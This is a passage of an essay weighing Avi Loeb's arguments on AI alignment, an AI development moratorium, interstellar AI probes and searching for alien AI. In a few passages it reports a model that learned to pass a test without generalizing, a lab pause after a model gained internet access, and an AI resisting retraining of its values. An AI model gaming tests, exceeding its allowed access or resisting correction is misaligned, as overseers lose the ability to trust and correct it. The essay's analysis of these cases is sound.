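Some researchers think all this has the wrong goal. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that alignment "is not about loving humanity; it's about robust reasonable compliance." In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species. In their view, AI is a technology like electricity, and talk of children and partners starts from a mistaken premise.

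### Lipstick on a pig

Loeb sounds much less hopeful in his later essay on AI's hardware, also in The Debrief. He says there that training and supervision might amount to lipstick on a pig in the long run.

The two essays don't flatly contradict each other. Loeb says only that alignment "might" turn out this way, and even the hopeful parent in the first essay can't be sure that the child's values will last. He doesn't expect control to work forever in either essay. But his reasons conflict. In the parenting essay, he says that what works for humans should work for machines "made in the image of humans." In the later one, he considers AI alien because its hardware is so different from a brain. If that is right, human rewards and penalties may work no better on it than human training does.

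One way to reconcile them is to give up on shared values and settle for shared interests. Loeb suggests something like this in the later essay, where he writes that we might learn from alien probes or align our interests with theirs, and that the same motives guide our dealings with AI. This approach is much closer to Salib and Goldstein's bargain than to parenting.

Researchers can test how well training carries over to new situations. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the writer Nate Soares drew an analogy to evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat well because of the foods around them, but once people had invented foods like Oreos, the same taste no longer did. Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI to break down in a similar way once its circumstances change enough.

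The results from 2026 are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. When the models were then tested on fictional dilemmas of their own, their misbehavior fell to about zero, even though facing a dilemma is quite different from giving advice about one. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

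That last result is a good example of lipstick, because the model learned to pass the test and little else. The advice training looks more like successful parenting, since the model seems to have learned something general from the reasons behind good behavior. But Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, was more pessimistic overall in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

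Loeb was right to worry that alignment might be shallow, but the evidence doesn't support his explanation that silicon is the cause. In the May experiments, different kinds of training gave very different results on the same general kind of silicon hardware. If silicon were the cause, changing the training shouldn't have helped so much. The material a model learns from seems to matter a good deal more, and people can change it.

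### The case against a moratorium

In March 2023, a month before the parenting essay, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. About 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, according to Fortune (2025). Loeb thought a forced slowdown wouldn't work. He argued that the financial and technical barriers to progress were low and the rewards were high. Even if governments restricted public work, they would continue the work in secret programs for national security and political control. He contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which need special materials that can't be obtained without a government's help.

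The barriers to developing frontier AI were high. Altman said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and a one-gigawatt data center now costs tens of billions of dollars to build. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. These chips are a scarce input for AI, similar to enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Loeb's forecast that a shortage of electricity would halt AI's exponential growth is also hard to reconcile with the idea that almost anyone can develop it.

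His case is stronger over several years. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls threefold each year, a $100 million training run would cost about $1.2 million after four years. The best downloadable models are Chinese and only months behind the leading American ones. Governments could probably have enforced a six-month pause on the largest training runs, because few companies could afford them. A permanent ban on models at GPT-4's level would have been far harder to enforce, since many more people could soon have built one.

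Secret programs are a more serious objection to a moratorium. The Manhattan Project hid whole factories, so high cost doesn't rule out secrecy. A gigawatt data center is hard to hide from satellites, but it's much easier to hide what its chips are doing. The objection also applies to Loeb's own system of rewards and penalties, because a government that would ignore a limit on training probably wouldn't let its classified AI sue for its rights or stand trial.

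Three years later, the heads of the labs were among those asking to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to slow automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for labs and countries to cooperate on pacing, with more outside observers, as Franzen recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). Days earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Amodei's company, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

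In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture," meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

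These proposals avoid part of Loeb's objection because they focus on a few companies at the frontier, where the barriers are highest, and allow development to continue. OpenAI has also shown that a lab can stop briefly. It paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after one gained limited access to the internet. But one lab's 11-day pause doesn't show that rivals would accept a longer one. Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, finds that China's leaders acknowledge the risks but that the country keeps releasing products. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues for slowing down anyway, because nobody knows how to keep the most capable systems reliably under human control, and treats competition with China as a problem for negotiators. Loeb's worry about secrecy still stands, because evaluators inside American labs wouldn't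 see a classified program in either country.

His mention of political control points to another danger, which he says little more about in the parenting essay. An AI system could obey perfectly and still do terrible things if the wrong people gave the orders. Franzen worries about this more than about extinction. It also gives Loeb a better argument for autonomy than the one about rebellion, because an AI with values of its own might refuse to help a dictator. But it would have to keep those values while its owner tried to train them out, and alignment training doesn't yet reliably produce values that robust.

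## AI probes and the search for extraterrestrial AI

Loeb expects autonomous machines to make the long journeys between stars, and he thinks other civilizations may already have sent some here. An AI that left the solar system would be beyond its owners' control. A spacecraft at the nearest star would have to wait more than eight years for a reply from Earth, so it would have to make nearly every decision itself.

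### Why machines would make the trip

Loeb's main reason is travel time. Fox News quoted him in June 2023 as saying that chemical rockets would need 50,000 years to reach even the nearest star, and that AI systems have the patience for this and can "remain dormant" on the way. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years (about 40 trillion kilometers) away, so reaching it in 50,000 years takes an average speed of about 25 kilometers per second. Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at 17 kilometers per second and would need about 75,000 years to cover that distance, so Loeb's figure is realistic.

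The trip would take a human crew some 2,000 generations. Loeb argued in his 2021 Scientific American article *How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe* that evolution did not select living creatures for such a trip. But nobody has built a machine that could survive it either. Voyager 1 has worked for almost 50 years, a thousandth of the time needed, and its plutonium loses half its power every 88 years. A dormant probe would use less energy, but radiation would still damage its chips.

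Loeb's probes would overcome this by repairing and copying themselves. A self-replicating probe, also called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, builds new probes from materials it finds. Loeb imagines an AI doing this with a 3D printer. If every probe built two others and then stopped working, 37 rounds of copying would produce more than 100 billion probes, roughly one for each star in the Milky Way.

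Travel would take up most of the time probes need to spread through the galaxy. At 25 kilometers per second, a probe needs 1.2 billion years to cross the galaxy's 100,000 light-years. Loeb's figure of less than a billion years, in The Debrief's *Discovering Extraterrestrials Offers Benefits, Not An Existential Risk*, is a little low. His estimate in The Debrief that such probes could fill interstellar space in less than a few billion years is safer. Many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so a single early civilization would have had time to spread its probes across the galaxy.

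The 3D printer is the weakest part of this plan. Printers can make metal and plastic parts, but they can't make the advanced chips that an AI runs on. Making those chips requires extremely pure silicon, many other chemicals and some of the most complicated machines ever built, so a probe would have to carry or build an entire industry to make them. Loeb points out that microbes copy themselves, which proves that self-replication is possible. But microbes do it through molecular-scale chemistry, without needing a chip factory.

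In June 2026 Loeb turned from AI probes to biological ones. According to IBTimes UK's *Humans May Be 'Autonomous Probes' Created by Aliens, Avi Loeb Claims* (2026), a student in France asked him why we see no self-replicating probes, if machines moving at 1% of the speed of light could colonize the galaxy in a few hundred thousand years. At that speed, crossing the galaxy would actually take at least 10 million years, which is still short by cosmic standards. Loeb replied that he meets intelligent, self-repairing probes every day and that "they are called humans." He argued that an advanced civilization might grow its astronauts from living tissue, because brains use much less power than chips, and he asked whether aliens had built us.

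Aliens almost certainly didn't build humans directly. Humans share their genetic code with bacteria and most of their genes with chimpanzees, so at most aliens could have seeded the first microbes about four billion years ago, and they couldn't have known that humans would result. Loeb's engineering point is better, but it weakens his earlier case for silicon, because if engineered life makes the best probe, an interstellar visitor might be alive.

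### The energy argument

Loeb also needs a reason for probes to come here, because drifting junk would rarely hit Earth. In *Could the Hidden Answer to Fermi's Paradox Be Stealth AI Probes?* (The Debrief, 2025), he calculates that civilizations would have to discard ten quadrillion objects per star for one to strike Earth each decade. He thinks probes would steer towards stars for energy, which would make them far easier to find.

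By his refuelling calculation, a probe that passes a star at twice the distance collects half as much energy. That holds if the probe moves in a straight line at a constant speed v, in which case each square meter of its panels collects

energy = L ÷ (4bv),

where L is the star's power and b is the distance of closest approach. For a probe passing the Sun at Earth's distance at 25 kilometers per second, that comes to about 7,100 kilowatt-hours, if the panels always face the Sun and waste nothing. An American home uses that much in about eight months. Halfway to the nearest star, a square meter would collect about 0.05 kilowatt-hours, enough to charge a phone three times.

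The Sun's gravity would actually accelerate the probe from 25 to about 49 kilometers per second by the time it reached Earth's distance, leaving it less time to collect light. Gravity would also bend the probe's path around the Sun, which makes up for part of the loss. Together these effects reduce the energy collected by 29%. The probe near Earth would therefore collect about 96,000 times as much as the distant one, which is even closer to Loeb's figure of 100,000.

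But the formula favors getting as close to the star as possible, not staying in the habitable zone, where a planet can have liquid water. The Debrief essay rules out going that close because a probe at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun would heat up to more than a thousand degrees and might melt. Yet NASA's Parker Solar Probe, protected by a heat shield, has passed the Sun at less than a twentieth of Earth's distance.

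Loeb's other reason is water, which a probe could split into hydrogen and oxygen for fuel. The probe would have to stop to collect it. Even if it were moving in the same direction as Earth, it would have to slow down by about 19 kilometers per second, and a rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen would use about 70 tonnes of fuel for each tonne it stopped. Braking in the atmosphere could save much of that fuel, but the probe would still have to escape Earth's gravity afterwards. Comets and small icy moons also have water, and leaving them takes very little fuel. The energy argument therefore gives probes a good reason to approach stars, but a much weaker one to visit planets like Earth.

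### Sending AI in our place

Loeb wants people to send their own probes and hopes they will carry human culture. In an email reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he suggested giving AI systems our preferred values and goals, much as we educate children, and then launching them with 3D printers towards habitable planets. The Museum of Science's *Can AI Find Life Beyond Earth?* (2024) describes his idea that these systems could spread like dandelion seeds on the wind and print things we care about from local materials. Scientific American's *Looking for Interstellar Monuments* extends this hope to aliens, whose immortal machines might be preserving a dead civilization's legacy.

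In another essay in The Debrief, Loeb proposes a single AI that would represent all humans, even long after the Sun has boiled off the oceans. He contrasts it with the Golden Record on the Voyager spacecraft, which holds 115 images and a selection of sounds. The record is limited, but its contents can't change. An AI that learned from experience and copied itself for thousands of years might end up with values that nobody on Earth would recognize, and its makers would be too far away to correct it. They could freeze its parameters before launch, but then it would lose much of the adaptability that makes an AI better than a record. They would also have to decide whose values represent everyone.

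The number of probes Loeb envisions is also hard to reconcile with their cost. In his 2023 essay on the benefits of contact, he suggested that the world's military budget of $2 trillion a year could pay for tens of billions of probes by the end of the century. That spending would total about $154 trillion, or a few thousand dollars per probe, including launch.

The Moon is a more practical case, and Loeb argued for sending AI astronauts there in an April 2026 essay. The debate was already old. The cosmologist Martin Rees, Britain's former Astronomer Royal, had taken a similar position in *Artemis should be the last NASA mission to send astronauts*. Two weeks before his essay, Loeb had written about the need for "artificial gravity health centers" on the Moon, an expense that sending machines would avoid.

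The usual reply is that astronauts work faster. The Planetary Society's *Why send people back to the Moon?* cites estimates that astronauts cost up to 100 times as much as rovers but are up to 1,000 times more efficient. If both upper limits applied to the same mission, each dollar spent on astronauts would buy ten times as much work as a dollar spent on rovers. Steve Squyres, who led the science for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, said a person could do a rover's daily work in under a minute.

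But those rovers were slow partly because they had to wait for instructions from Earth. A radio signal reaches the Moon in 1.3 seconds, so people on Earth can drive a lunar rover almost in real time, and a capable AI wouldn't have to wait at all. Loeb's AI astronauts would remove one of the main causes of the gap, but they would still need hands as good as a person's. The case for human astronauts also includes prestige and adventure, which a robot can't supply. For science alone, Loeb is probably right that space exploration is moving toward AI astronauts.

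### What an encounter might be like

In the Fox News interview, Loeb said that we could use our AI systems to interpret alien ones, and that the alien systems "might feel a kinship" to ours. This develops his earlier idea that AI scientists would recognize their technological relatives.

It isn't clear what kinship between our AI and an alien one would consist of. Two machines don't have much in common just because neither is alive. Today's LLMs learned from human writing, so they share far more with us than they would with a machine trained on another planet's records. Even if both ran on silicon, that wouldn't help one understand the other's language. The practical half of the claim is sounder, because an AI could search an alien signal for patterns faster than people could, even if it felt no kinship with the sender.

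Loeb went further in a January 18, 2026 essay called "What If 3I/ATLAS Is AI/ATLAS?" He still accepted that the object was most likely a comet, according to IBTimes UK's *Avi Loeb Sparks Global Storm*. IBTimes UK's *What If 3I/ATLAS Is AI/ATLAS?* (2026) reports that he ranked it at 4 on his own 10-point scale, which runs from natural objects to confirmed technology.

The odd features of 3I/ATLAS's path, gas and jets are at best evidence that someone built it, not that it can think. A dead spacecraft would also be artificial, so 3I/ATLAS is less likely to be an AI than to be artificial, which is already unlikely. The best sign of intelligence would be a response, such as a reply to a message or a change of course that escaping gas couldn't explain.

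Loeb noted in a December title that 3I/ATLAS "ignores Earth." That should count slightly against the idea that it was a probe sent to study us, but an AI could have reasons to ignore us. A critic at The NESS (2026) complains that Loeb treated ʻOumuamua's approach to Earth as a sign that aliens wanted to observe us, and 3I/ATLAS's distance as a sign that they wanted to hide. An object's distance from Earth isn't evidence for aliens if being near and being far both count as signs of them.

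Loeb has also changed his mind about whether alien AI would be dangerous. In the 2021 essay in Scientific American, he warned that first impressions can mislead, as the Trojan Horse did. He wanted scientists to work out what data a probe was seeking and then see how it reacted to us, while the United Nations coordinated every government's response. Yet he ended with the image of a gunfight in which whoever draws first may survive, and a government that took this seriously would act without waiting for the United Nations.

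Two years later he disagreed with Stephen Hawking, who had warned in 2010 that aliens might threaten humanity's existence. Loeb gave two main reasons. Visitors would probably be so advanced that we would look to them like ants in a crack in the pavement, so they would have no reason to fear us. Aggressive species would also damage themselves in conflicts, so peaceful ones would last longer.

Neither reason is very reassuring. People pave over ants without being afraid of them. The second reason also conflicts with Loeb's 2021 argument that natural selection would favor technology that multiplies, spreads fast and dominates the galaxy. Both pressures might exist, but we would be most likely to meet whatever spread furthest, even if it didn't last longest. By 2025 he allowed that "interstellar predators" might have silenced the civilizations that broadcast most loudly, which is close to Hawking's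 fear.

Loeb's assumption that visitors would be ahead of us is easier to defend. In *Is A Nearby Advanced Alien Civilization Out There Waiting To Pounce*, Cowing (2026) reports on a study that questions whether alien life would be far more advanced than life on Earth. But Loeb is talking about visitors, and any who reached us first would be ahead of us in at least one important way.

Loeb's warning of May 2026 depends less on what the aliens want. According to IBTimes UK's *Alien Invasion Involving Advanced AI Could Trigger A Global Financial Collapse*, he argued that the mere discovery of an AI-guided device could shake financial markets, and that a reckless military response could harm everyone. Helen McCaw, a financial expert, had separately urged the Bank of England to plan for a run on the banks. Loeb compared contact to dating and advised checking first that the partner was "not a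 serial killer," but he still hoped to learn from visitors.

Nobody has the authority to make that check on humanity's behalf. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, notes that existing international guidelines for handling a detection are voluntary and unenforceable, and doubts that the United Nations could lead in its current form.

### The SETAI proposal

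On September 13, 2026, when calls to slow AI development were prominent in the news, Loeb proposed a new field called SETAI in "Defining a New Research Frontier on the Search for Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence." Portal Vigília's *Avi Loeb propõe trocar SETI por SETAI* (2026) summarizes his argument, which starts from what is happening on Earth. A biological species invents radio and computers, and soon builds an AI much more capable than itself. The species may then die out, lose its importance or live alongside machines that do most of the work. In each case, the civilization is a machine civilization for most of its existence.

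SETI has mostly looked for narrowband radio signals, which span a narrow range of frequencies and have few natural sources. Loeb thinks a civilization might send such signals only briefly. Its machines might not share our curiosity or wish for company, and they might communicate in ways we can't detect. This could explain why SETI has found no confirmed signals, even if civilizations don't destroy themselves.

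The idea long predates its name. Physics Today's *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* traces SETI's concern with AI to the 1960s, when the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky named the creation of artificial intelligent beings as a possible crisis for civilizations. Knapton's *Astronomer Royal* (2015) reported Rees's prediction that first contact would be with machines. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio called organic intelligence "just a brief phase" and used that idea to address the Fermi paradox. In June 2026, Tomaswick's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* described a paper by Sergey Ivliev on the same theme. Loeb's main contribution is to propose a separate field of research.

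A brief biological phase doesn't by itself explain why we haven't heard from other civilizations. Rees pointed out in 2021, in a passage that Mind Matters' *Astronomer* quotes, that an organic civilization may last a few thousand years while its machines last for billions. If so, more civilizations should exist at any given time, and we should notice more of them unless the machines are quiet.

Rees and Livio argue that machines wouldn't evolve by natural selection and so needn't be aggressive or expansionist. But probes that copied themselves with small errors would undergo natural selection, as Loeb said in 2021, and those that spread would soon outnumber those that didn't. One such lineage would be enough to fill the galaxy. Loeb uses this argument to show that probes may be here, but it also makes it harder for him to explain why we have found none.

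### How long a civilization stays visible

In July 2026, two months before Loeb's proposal, the radio astronomer Michael Garrett put numbers on a similar idea. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, describes a civilization's level of technology as a quantity K that grows exponentially at a rate α. We can detect it only between a lower level, Kmin, where its signals become strong enough, and an upper level, Kmax, where it moves on to methods that we don't know how to observe. The time it takes to grow from one to the other is

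detectable period = ln(Kmax ÷ Kmin) ÷ α.

Garrett takes Kmax to be a million times Kmin, and the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. If technology doubles every five years, α is about 0.14 per year and the civilization stays detectable for about 100 years. If α is 1 per year, which means doubling about every eight months, the period is 13.8 years. The choice of a million has a limited effect, because a ratio of a trillion would only double the period, from 13.8 to about 28 years in the 1-per-year case.

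Crawford supposes, for the sake of argument, that one new technological civilization appears in the galaxy every year. If each is detectable for 13.8 years, about 14 would be detectable at any time among more than 100 billion stars, so it would not be surprising that radio telescopes have missed them.

But the result depends on Kmax. Garrett assumes that sufficiently advanced technology becomes invisible to us, and uses the formula to calculate how soon. If technology grows along with energy use, a civilization could instead become easier to detect. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. If that grew at a continuous rate of 1 per year, we would need the Sun's entire output in about 31 years, and a civilization that captured all of its star's light would be easy to detect. Garrett acknowledges that physical limits, old beacons and surviving structures could all lengthen the detectable period,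 and recommends searching for waste heat as well as radio signals.

### What SETAI could rule out

Loeb writes that alien machines might use quantum effects, gravitational waves, dark matter or dark energy, though nobody knows whether such technologies are possible. In the 2025 essay on stealth probes, he wrote that we would mistake machines with "dark" technologies for odd comets, bits of space trash or UAP. An AI that can hide using unknown physics would be consistent with any odd object and with an empty sky, so no observation could count as evidence for or against it.

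More ordinary machines are easier to test for, because anything that uses energy in a way we understand has to get rid of heat. If machines surrounded a star like the Sun with collectors at Earth's distance, the outside of the structure would be about 120°C and glow in the infrared. A survey that found no such glow around a million stars would rule out such structures around those stars.

Debris is useful because it can outlast whoever made it. Crawford calculates that if one new civilization arose each year, about ten billion would have arisen over the galaxy's history, and roughly a tenth of all stars would have hosted one. A short detectable period would explain why we don't hear them, but not why none left anything here. Crawford suggests searching lunar soil for microscopic specks of unusual alloys, which starlight would have pushed out of other planetary systems. Even civilizations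 in hiding might not have been able to stop these specks from drifting here. If careful searches found none, that would limit how many spacefaring civilizations, of living beings or machines, there can have been.

Small probes are much harder to rule out. Loeb estimates that millions of meter-sized interstellar objects are inside Earth's orbit at any time, and says that our biggest telescopes can't see one unless it comes within about one Earth diameter of us. That limit is too pessimistic, since in 2023 an astronomer spotted a rock about a meter across at 233,000 kilometers, some 18 times that far, hours before it burned up over France. But even with a million such objects inside Earth's orbit, the chance that one is that close at any given moment is less than 1%. The lack of detections so far is therefore almost no evidence about whether small probes exist.

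Steve Croft, a radio astronomer at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *In the search for alien life* that a superintelligence's motives almost don't matter to the search "if you build a good enough anomaly detector." Such a detector would let SETAI avoid guessing what machines want. It would also flag many strange natural objects, and Loeb's growing list of anomalies for 3I/ATLAS shows how easily they accumulate when nobody has said in advance which ones would count.

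On April 29, 2026, Loeb asked NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, to intercept an interstellar object that he called 4I/Rubin. A spacecraft flying past such an object could photograph its surface, and the pictures could prove Loeb wrong if he had first said what he expected a machine to look like.
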